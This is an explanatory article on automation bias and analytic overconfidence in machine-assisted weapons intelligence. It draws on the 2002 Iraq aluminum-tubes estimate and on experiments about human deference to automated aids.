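# Automation bias and analytic overconfidence in machine-assisted weapons intelligence

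## What are automation bias and analytic overconfidence?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. Analytic overconfidence is being more certain of intelligence judgments than their record of accuracy supports. Both matter in weapons intelligence, the work of establishing whether a government or group has or is trying to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. States hide such programs, so analysts rarely have direct proof. A false alarm can help start a war, and an undetected program can leave a country unprepared for an attack. US agencies now use software to find objects in satellite images, sort reports and draft assessments. It is an open question whether that software makes people overconfident.

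### From a satellite image to a policymaker

Policymakers cannot inspect a foreign missile site themselves. *AI and Expertise*, by William Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst), therefore describes intelligence as a delegation in which policymakers give an intelligence service the jobs of gathering information about the world and interpreting it. Software now plays a part in both jobs, as the invented case below illustrates.

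The case begins with a collection manager, the official who decides what satellites photograph, who has more requests than satellite passes. A planning program proposes targets for the next orbit, and the manager accepts them. The satellite photographs an industrial complex in a country that denies having chemical weapons. An image model trained on pictures of known depots draws a box around four buildings at the northern edge and labels them "possible chemical weapons storage", with a model score of 0.87. A model score is the number a model attaches to an output, often between 0 and 1, and it may or may not be a calibrated probability. The system alerts an imagery analyst, who sees the box before anything else in the frame.

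The imagery analyst studies the fences, vents and vehicles, agrees that the buildings look like a depot, and files a report. The report goes to an all-source analyst, who combines imagery with intercepted messages, agents' reports and public material. One program has already translated the intercepts and ranked them by relevance, so no human will ever read most of them. Another has summarized the local press on the complex. A language model then drafts the assessment, and the analyst rewrites it.

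Colleagues and other agencies review the draft. The final version is finished intelligence, an assessment that analysts write for policymakers, as opposed to the raw reports it draws on. A national security adviser reads one paragraph of it before a meeting and asks a chatbot a follow-up question. By then software has been used at six points, of which the adviser has seen only the last: planning the photograph, detecting the buildings, translating and ranking the intercepts, summarizing the press, drafting the text and answering the adviser's question.

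### Errors of reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how users who over-rely on a system monitor it and the task less closely, give it more responsibility than its designers intended, and in severe cases trust it over contrary evidence. This can happen even when the system is not sophisticated. The paper's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

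An analyst can rely heavily on a model without being biased. Suppose eight in ten of the image model's depot alerts prove right. An analyst who gives a new alert an 80% chance of being right, and then checks it, trusts the model the right amount. Automation bias begins when the analyst treats the alert as settled and skips the checks that would have caught the two in ten that are wrong.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated aid. For example, the analyst reports a weapons depot because of the model's label, but the four buildings hold fertilizer. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a real depot stands two kilometers to the south, but the model draws no box there and the analyst never looks. Omission errors are harder to discover afterwards, since a wrong report leaves a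 document that someone can dispute.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. For example, an analyst might dismiss a valid alert because the same model once mistook a dairy for a depot. Kahn and colleagues examine military cases of both errors. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed wrong directions from the machine, while a bias against automation caused the harm in the case of the Navy's AEGIS combat system. Telling analysts to trust software less would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

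### Overconfidence and calibration

Analysts can be overconfident whether or not they use a machine. An analyst who says that each of twenty sites is "almost certainly" a weapons facility, but is right about only twelve, is overconfident whether the suspicion came from a model, a human source or a hunch.

Analytic overconfidence is measured by calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the sites that a well-calibrated analyst gives a 70% chance of being weapons facilities, about 70% should turn out to be weapons facilities. A single site can't show whether an analyst is well calibrated, because a 70% judgment that proves false may still have been sound. Assessing calibration requires many judgments with known outcomes, and these are scarce in weapons intelligence because weapons programs are rare, the truth may take decades to emerge, and governments classify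 the judgments. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful judgments. Someone who answers "50%" to every statement on a list where half are true is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which statements are true.

The largest public set of such judgments from security professionals comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements about military, political and economic affairs were true, for example that NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defense. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The error was larger at 90% (33 points) than at 10% (22 points), so the officials were more inclined to believe false statements than to disbelieve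 true ones. If that inclination carries over to statements such as "these buildings store chemical weapons", it makes false alarms more likely.

Whether it does carry over is less clear. The officials were answering a survey of 30 to 40 questions, not writing assessments that colleagues would critique, and the results measure intuition. Studies of real intelligence forecasts, which *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also reviews, have produced mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian unit working on the Middle East were underconfident. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 US forecasts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. In the study closest to weapons work, Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgments of the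 US intelligence agencies on major questions. He found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

People use "confident" to mean two different things, which intelligence agencies try to keep separate. Likelihood is the stated probability that a judgment is correct. Analytic confidence is how sound analysts rate the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment, usually as low, moderate or high. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to all US intelligence agencies, allows confidence to be based on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

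"Probably, with low confidence" is a coherent judgment. For example, one team's evidence for a chemical depot might be a single satellite image and an untested informant. This evidence favors a depot over a fertilizer store, which justifies "probably" (55 to 80% on the US scale), but one good report could overturn it. Another team might reach the same "probably" from three years of images and several proven sources that point in different directions. That team could be more confident in its judgment, because one more report would be unlikely to change it much.

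The CIA publicly made a judgment of the first sort in January 2025, when it favored one explanation despite weak evidence. In a statement printed by CBS News, the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, though it still considered both plausible. Fortune (2025) explained that the low rating indicated deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence.

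Some pairings of probability and confidence do not make sense. In a research note dating from 2019, National Intelligence University (2024) contrasted two forecasts about invented countries. It is plausible to hold with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to hold with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. This is because, if an analyst's probabilities are consistent, today's figure equals the average of the figures the analyst expects to hold after seeing more evidence. At 70%, the chance that new evidence will lower the figure to 50% can be as high as 60%, provided that the other 40% of outcomes would bring certainty (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70). At 97%, the chance of a fall to 50% is at most 6%. An analyst who thinks new evidence may well undercut a judgment therefore cannot consistently call it almost certain.

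In practice, the likelihood and confidence scales overlap. National Intelligence University pointed out that the same factors, above all source quality, affect both. It also found that agencies disagreed about what separates low, moderate and high confidence, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers were confused when both kinds of language appeared in one sentence. ODNI forbids that combination in analytic products, but the CIA's public statement on COVID-19 used "low confidence" and "more likely" in the same sentence.

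### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a government accuses its neighbor of storing chemical weapons, but inspectors find only fertilizer. Commentators will probably blame "the AI", and they may be right, but three different things could have happened.

The tool may have been wrong. The model had learned from pictures of depots with a certain kind of fence, and the fertilizer store had the same fence. This is a technical fault, and an attentive analyst can catch the resulting error before passing it on.

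Or the analyst may have trusted the tool too much and passed the alert along without studying the vents or asking what else the buildings could be. That failure can occur even when the tool is right. If the buildings do hold chemical weapons, the report is correct, nobody investigates, and the analyst still has the habit of not checking when the next alert arrives.

The last possibility is that the reader took the result as firmer than the analyst meant. The model gave a fair alert, the analyst checked it and wrote "probably", with a separate sentence on low confidence, and the adviser told the president that the neighbor had a depot. The COVID-19 judgment was misread this way within days. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, faulted a Daily Mail headline that said the CIA now held that "Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which omitted both the likelihood and the confidence level.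 The form of finished intelligence encourages such readings. As an essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, points out, the document leaves out the alternative hypotheses and the doubts about sources that the analyst considered.

Each failure needs a different fix. Better training images would have helped with the fence but not with the adviser. A more accurate model might make the analyst's habit worse, because the analyst would have fewer reminders that checking is worthwhile.

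### What US agencies use in late 2026

Object detection in imagery is the most established use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, runs the imagery side of Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that detect and identify objects in images and video, direct analysts to unusual activity and feed their detections into other military systems. A second program, ASPEN, started a five-year overhaul of NGA's analysis in May 2023 to cope with a near tripling of data. NGA also plans a service that would continuously offer options to collection managers, like the planning program in the invented case. The agency says Maven has helped it achieve aims that include accuracy equal to or better than human performance, but it gives no error rates.

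Other agencies use software to process speech and text. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, uses programs to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on a small share of millions of intercepts, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The CIA's OSIRIS, built on large language models, summarizes public material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The same piece mentions AI-generated products that reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it doesn't identify any. Machine-made imagery products do carry a label.

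The CIA has expanded its use of AI quickly. In May 2024 an interviewer for Fortune (2024) knew of only one large-scale use of a language model there, OSIRIS. On April 9, 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms, which would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that claim is hard to sustain because drafting key judgments, the conclusions that busy policymakers read first, involves some of that thinking.

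It is unclear how independently the machine wrote that first report. Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relays Politico's description of a "fully autonomous" report. Even if no human drafted the report, one may have reviewed it. None of these accounts settles that question or identifies the report's subject or readers, and no further details seem to have emerged since. On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke of widespread adoption of AI and of taking "smart risks" with it (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He added that only people can decide which path to follow, but did not mention the report.

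Little of this use is publicly tied to nuclear, biological or chemical programs. NGA names no such program in its account of Maven and ASPEN. Ratcliffe credited the CIA with the intelligence behind the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities but did not attribute any of it to AI. The nearest public example is the later 38-day air campaign against Iran. According to The Cipher Brief, AI combined targeting data in that campaign to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets. But targeting is mostly a matter of locating a known kind of object, while the analyst with the four buildings has to work out what they are for. There is no public record of how often software has helped or misled analysts on that question.

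## How did the 2002 Iraq estimate reach high confidence?

The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes has the fullest public record of analysts deciding what an ambiguous object was for. In 2001 the US government learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of the tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium for a bomb, while Energy Department analysts thought it wanted them for rockets. The CIA's view prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, and the United States invaded Iraq five months later. Postwar investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

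The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) reconstructed the dispute from classified files. The *Case Study* is the Iraq chapter of the report by a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The estimate is a well-documented case of overconfidence about weapons, and the analysts became overconfident largely through technical work with measurements, tolerances and test results. It is not a case of automation bias, because no automated aid gave them bad advice.

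### Rotors and rockets

Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very hard and strong aluminum alloy. UN resolutions barred it from importing them because such tubes can serve as rotors in a gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The heavier uranium drifts toward the wall, and the lighter kind that a bomb needs collects nearer the axis. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them and runs them continuously for years. A rotor has to be strong enough to spin at extreme speeds, and its walls should be thin because extra weight takes more energy to spin and strains the suspension.

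A rocket motor case has to be light but strong enough to hold the pressure of burning propellant. High-strength aluminum suits that purpose too, and Pentagon rocket engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was the usual choice worldwide for low-cost rockets. The committee compared the tubes' measurements, in millimeters, with those for both uses.

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Iraq's own late-1980s rotor | Beams rotor | Zippe rotor (closest version) |
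|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 900 | 651 | about 900 | 332 |
| Outer diameter | 81 | 81 | 96 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | 84 | 69.85 | 74.2 |
| Wall | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6 | 3.175 | 1 |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | duralumin | duralumin | 2000-series aluminum |

The tubes exactly match those of the Nasser 81, Iraq's copy of the Italian Medusa rocket. Iraq had declared the earlier tubes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, as parts for this rocket. The tubes only partly match the centrifuge rotors. Their inner diameter is close to that of a rotor designed by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe, but his rotor was about a third as long and had walls less than a third as thick. Their length and wall thickness resemble a design by the American Jesse Beams, which nobody had ever got working in a production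 plant.

Every agency agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, that consensus led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. This was a mistake, because a possible use shows only that a hypothesis could be true. Evidence favors a hypothesis when it is more likely if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The tubes exactly matched an existing Iraqi rocket, which is far more likely if the buyer is making rockets.

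### The CIA's case and the dissents

On April 10, 2001, the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", without explaining why. The Energy Department replied a day later that the diameter was barely large enough for a practical centrifuge and that the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon, though it didn't identify one that fitted, the Nasser 81, until May 9. In June foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000 tubes, which gave the agencies samples to measure. The CIA then reported that the dimensions "match" Zippe's design and that the specifications far exceeded those of any known conventional weapon. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found both statements incorrect.

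The fuller case the CIA set out in September 2002 still had some merit. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. The only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help used aluminum rotors, so it might have chosen a design it could build over a better one. It was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which a centrifuge plant would need. The WMD Commission found it harder to judge whether the tubes were suitable for centrifuges than whether they were suitable for rockets.

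Several other arguments failed when someone checked them. The CIA thought the price of up to $17.50 a tube was suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27. The CIA also cited Iraq's use of middlemen, but Iraq had to conceal any military purchase and used front companies even for goods it could buy legally. Iraq had tested the tubes under internal pressure, a standard test for rocket motors but not for rotors.

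The tight tolerances, meaning how little each tube could depart from its specified size, were harder to explain because Iraq asked for more precision than rockets need. Pentagon engineers said the tubes would still make good rockets, and that inexperienced designers tend to demand too much precision. But the Energy Department pointed out that the tolerances were two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum rotor. The precision therefore fit neither theory well, but the CIA treated it only as evidence against the rocket theory.

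The Energy Department objected mainly that these tubes would make very poor centrifuges. One department analyst told Senate staff that if Iraq really planned to use the tubes this way, "we should just give them the tubes." Iraq would need between 10,000 and 16,000 of the centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and only Russia and the European consortium Urenco had ever run more than 10,000 centrifuges. No report showed Iraq buying the thousands of bearings and end caps that the centrifuges would also need.

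The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the Army's specialists in conventional ground weapons, sided with the CIA and in September 2002 judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket cases. NGIC's two main rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, or the tolerances of the Medusa or comparable American rockets.

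### The spin tests

The CIA hired contractors to test whether the tubes could survive a centrifuge's speed. A Zippe machine of about this diameter runs at 90,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), which moves the outer wall of an 81 mm tube at roughly 380 meters per second. Before the estimate appeared, the contractors spun one unbalanced tube to 60,000 rpm. The agencies cited this in the estimate as a "rough indication" that the tube would work as a rotor and noted that faster tests would follow. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so at 60,000 rpm the tube bore only about 44% of the stress it would bear at 90,000.

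In January 2003 the CIA reported that the tubes had "successfully spun to 90,000 rpm". Its written account, dated January 28, described five tests. Four failed or ended early because of imbalance or faulty equipment, and in the fifth a section of tube ran at 90,000 rpm for two hours. After questions from the Energy Department, the CIA issued a corrected account on May 5, after the invasion. The contractors had run 31 tests, not five. Only one sample reached 90,000 rpm without visible deformation, and it ran for 65 minutes. Three others reached 95,000 to 100,100 rpm, but vibration deformed them.

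The CIA concluded that the tubes were strong enough to spin at 90,000 rpm. The Energy Department concluded from the same numbers that they were not, because a rotor that must run for years needs a safety margin. The department wanted the tubes to survive about 20% above operating speed, or 108,000 rpm. One of its analysts compared the CIA's reasoning to revving a car briefly to 6,500 rpm and deciding that it could cross the country at that engine speed.

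Even a flawless test result would have settled little, because the agencies already agreed, from engineering calculations, that well-made tubes of this alloy could spin fast enough. They disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for, and a strong rocket tube would pass the same test. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the agency had not consulted the Energy Department because it was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove with the testing." The 90,000 rpm runs came too late to influence the estimate, but they hardened positions in the last weeks before the war.

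### The text of the estimate

Members of Congress asked for the estimate in September 2002, while debating military action. The agencies had never before devoted a National Intelligence Estimate to Iraq's weapons programs, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report. To save time, the drafters reused existing papers and took most of the passage on the tubes from the CIA's September paper. Analysts met on September 25 to settle the text.

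The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate in October 2002 and the original key judgments in July 2003. The National Security Archive, a research group that requests secret documents, obtained a redacted copy of the full estimate in June 2004. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They wrote that it would "probably" have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. A paragraph later, they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs.

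On the nuclear program, "most agencies" found "compelling evidence" that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding the means to enrich uranium. These were the CIA, DIA, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency now called NGA. They cited his personal interest in the tubes, the effort to buy them, and the magnets and machine tools. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. INR rejected both claims, writing that the detected activities did not "add up to a compelling case".

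The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. But the WMD Commission reports that they had only moderate confidence that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear program. A reader could therefore find Iraq's nuclear work under both confidence levels and might easily remember the higher one. The order of the text made this more likely, because the agencies twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before conceding, on page 13, that they knew less about it than they had before the Gulf War.

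### Why the centrifuge experts did not prevail

The Department of Energy (DOE) ran the national laboratories and was the government's main source of nuclear expertise, but each agency's view counts equally in an estimate. A senior intelligence official complained to the WMD Commission that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE". The agencies counted as "most agencies" included some with no special knowledge of centrifuges.

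The department also undermined its own case by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its program, which made the dispute over the tubes look like a technical disagreement within a consensus. Its reasons for agreeing were weak and included reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which later proved to be based on forged documents. The analyst who represented the department in the drafting denied that there was political pressure, but conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program.

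Senior officials heard little of the dispute. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA wrote at least nine more assessments of Iraq's tube purchases that added no new support for its view. Most went only to high-level policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not contest them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he did not learn of the disagreement until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

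Finally, the CIA did not pursue the evidence most likely to prove it wrong. One of its officers suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket to see whether the tubes fitted it. The WMD Commission found that the CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The agency's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had twice asked a foreign service about the Medusa and received nothing. Even if he had, the agency knew it lacked the most useful comparison and did not lower its confidence.

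### Deference to technical work

Two endorsements of the CIA's view that the tubes were for centrifuges added little independent support. The first came from NGIC, which had ruled out rockets without checking the relevant ones. Because NGIC's analysts were the rocket experts, their conclusion made CIA analysts more confident. The second came from outside contractors, who received a stack of the CIA's own data, including NGIC's analysis, on September 16, 2002. The contractors relied partly on that analysis, spoke to nobody at NGIC or the Energy Department about the data, and reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets.

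Policymakers who trusted this work could not check the engineering, so they had to judge it by who had done it and how sure those people sounded. The national security adviser reading an assessment built on an image model's alert is in a similar position. The spin tests also produced a figure, 60,000 rpm, that could mislead in the same way a model score can, because it was precise but was relevant only to a narrower question than the one that mattered.

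The comparison has limits. NGIC's analysts were people with reputations, and anyone could have asked them which rockets they had used for comparison. Unlike the CIA's centrifuge analyst, an image model has no theory to defend, although the people who choose its training pictures may have a stake in its alerts. Most importantly, nobody involved was choosing between their own judgment and a machine's, so the tubes case cannot show how often software would cause such an error or whether it would have prevented this one. A search program might have shown NGIC's analysts the Energy Department's rocket measurements, which they said they had never received.

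Satellite imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and included ammunition depots that satellites had not previously photographed regularly. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, and they interpreted what they saw as new and increased activity. The WMD Commission found that much of this apparent activity may have simply reflected the larger number of images. Similarly, an image model that receives twice as many photographs may produce more alerts even if nothing on the ground has changed.

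### Layering

The WMD Commission used "layering" to mean building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. Suppose analysts think it 70% likely that trucks at a depot are moving chemical munitions, and 80% likely that, if they are, the country has recently added to its stockpile. This line of evidence supports only a 56% probability (0.7 × 0.8) that the country has added to its stockpile. If the next paper treats it as fact that the trucks are moving chemical munitions, the figure rises to 80% without any new evidence.

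The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, based mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and on its capacity to make more. Satellite images showed trucks and cargo moving at depots in ways that analysts associated with chemical munitions, so the agencies wrote that Iraq had added "much of" the stockpile in the past year. After the war, NGA analysts reviewed the images and decided that the movements were probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

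Confidence about one weapons program also raised confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical program. Then reports arrived of mobile biological weapons laboratories, nearly all from an informant called Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The senior analyst said that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence." One bad source thus raised confidence in both judgments, and a reader who saw them together could take each as support for the other.

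The nuclear judgment had a different weakness. The CIA and DIA said that without the tubes, they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The Energy Department reached the same conclusion without relying on the tubes. Each side rejected an important part of the other's reasoning, so their agreement was weaker corroboration than it seemed.

### What investigators found in Iraq

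Inspectors had begun to settle the question before the invasion. When the IAEA returned to Iraq in late 2002, it found the Nasser plant making rockets from the older tubes, with 13,000 finished rockets in stock. Many of the remaining tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted new ones with a protective coating. Inspectors used Iraqi paperwork to trace the tight tolerances, matching each approved change in the rocket's design to a request to suppliers. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets.

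According to the WMD Commission, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991 and that rocket production best explained the tubes. The group found no program to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm rotor. The former head of Iraq's enrichment work said such a machine was possible but impractical. Iraq already had 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 mm in diameter, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them in its rocket work.

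It was still hard to explain why Iraq was ordering tubes of higher quality than it strictly needed. It had used less precise tubes in the past and accepted poorer, domestically made ones in the months before the war. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear, with engineers tightening specifications to look effective to a demanding boss. CIA analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but as of March 2005 the agency had not published a reassessment.

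### Was it reasonable to believe that Iraq had weapons?

The Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* recounts that Robert Jervis, a political scientist whom the CIA hired to help it understand the failure, thought the basic belief reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear program and obstructed inspectors. Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* quotes a similar argument by Bruce Blair of the Center for Defense Information, a research group. Using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, Blair argued that Iraq's record justified a strong initial presumption of guilt.

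An invented example shows how such a presumption survives a fruitless search. An analyst begins 90% sure that Iraq has a hidden program. A search has an 80% chance of finding nothing if the program exists, because Iraq is good at hiding it, and is certain to find nothing if it doesn't. After an empty search, the analyst's confidence should fall only to about 88% (0.72 ÷ 0.82), because finding nothing is weak evidence against a program.

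This is a defense of the starting belief, but not of how analysts reasoned about the tubes. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and NGIC called the claim a cover story and treated it as a sign of guilt. They would surely have treated an admission as a sign of guilt too. Under Bayes' rule, both can't be evidence of a program, because if a denial raises the probability of one, an admission must lower it. The WMD Commission likewise accepted the original hypothesis as reasonable, but criticized analysts for growing so sure of it that they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

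Jervis also found errors that the agencies could have corrected, but he argued that better work would have made their assessments "less certain" rather than led to "a fundamentally different conclusion". In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner treat this as a devastating criticism. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), they write that some members of Congress might have wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt before voting for war, and that a 60% or 70% chance would not have met that standard.

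Others blame politics. Fulton Armstrong argued that the errors were not innocent, Commonweal reports. He sat from 2000 to 2004 on the National Intelligence Council, which oversees estimates. The writer Thomas Powers attributed the overestimate largely to political pressure. Jervis replied in The New York Review of Books that he had started from the same view and abandoned it. He wrote that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions, and that the American agencies most exposed to pressure had dissented.

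Jervis's point about foreign services is weaker than it looks. The WMD Commission says they agreed partly because they shared intelligence, often without naming its sources, so their judgments were not independent. British intelligence was also more cautious about the tubes than the American majority was. The dissents are better evidence, since INR belonged to a cabinet department and still rejected the nuclear judgment. The commission found no sign that pressure had changed any assessment, but the Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the consensus before a war suggests that politics influenced at least one agency without anyone giving an order.

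Jervis (2017) observed in *The mother of all post-mortems* that if Iraq had turned out to have weapons programs, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain. NGIC's analysts would still not have looked up the rocket, and the CIA would still have reported a few of its 31 spin tests as a success, but probably no commission would have asked about either.

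## When do people defer to machine advice?

Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people respond to machine advice, which the Iraq case could not show. The thousands of participants were mostly students or members of the public. They often followed a machine even when they could have seen that it was wrong, but they also ignored machines that were more accurate than they were. Which error they made depended partly on whether they had seen the machine fail and on how well they could do the task without it.

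### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential early experiment with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Students had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 of these events over eight short flights. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could check any message by looking at another part of the screen.

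Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated 81% on average. People can evidently rely too much on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy.

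The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was silent or wrong. If those rates held, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would reduce the total number of correct responses. But this total counts every event equally, which a weapons analyst cannot do. An image model could increase the number of buildings that analysts label correctly and still do more harm than good if the few it leads them to miss include a chemical weapons depot.

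Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch the mistakes, by comparing 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. The second member of each pair watched the same screen while solving arithmetic problems. The pairs did no better. Finished intelligence passes through several reviewers, who also have other work and may miss what the first analyst let through. However, they read a written argument at their own pace, which is a different task from watching gauges.

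### Why people check accurate aids less

In a 2010 review of such experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks direct their attention where they expect it to be useful. Checking an aid that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error, so they check less and give the time to other tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

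Some people make commission errors because they never look at the contradictory evidence. Others look at it but discount it, and still others look at it without taking it in. An agency that logged whether its analysts had opened the original satellite image would therefore identify only those who never looked.

Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an image model flags weapons depots, and 20 of every 100 alerts are false. Analysts catch 15 of the false ones, so five reach policymakers. In a new version only five are false, but analysts have stopped checking, so all five still reach policymakers, now from a model with a better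 reputation.

People with professional training still defer to wrong machine advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for invented patients, using software that warned of possible errors. In simple cases, correct software reduced the number of prescribing errors they missed by 38%, while incorrect software increased it by 33%. The students also accepted 52% to 66% of false alarms, depending on the type of case. Long experience may help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists less than that of novices, though still by a large amount.

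### Ignoring good advice

Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

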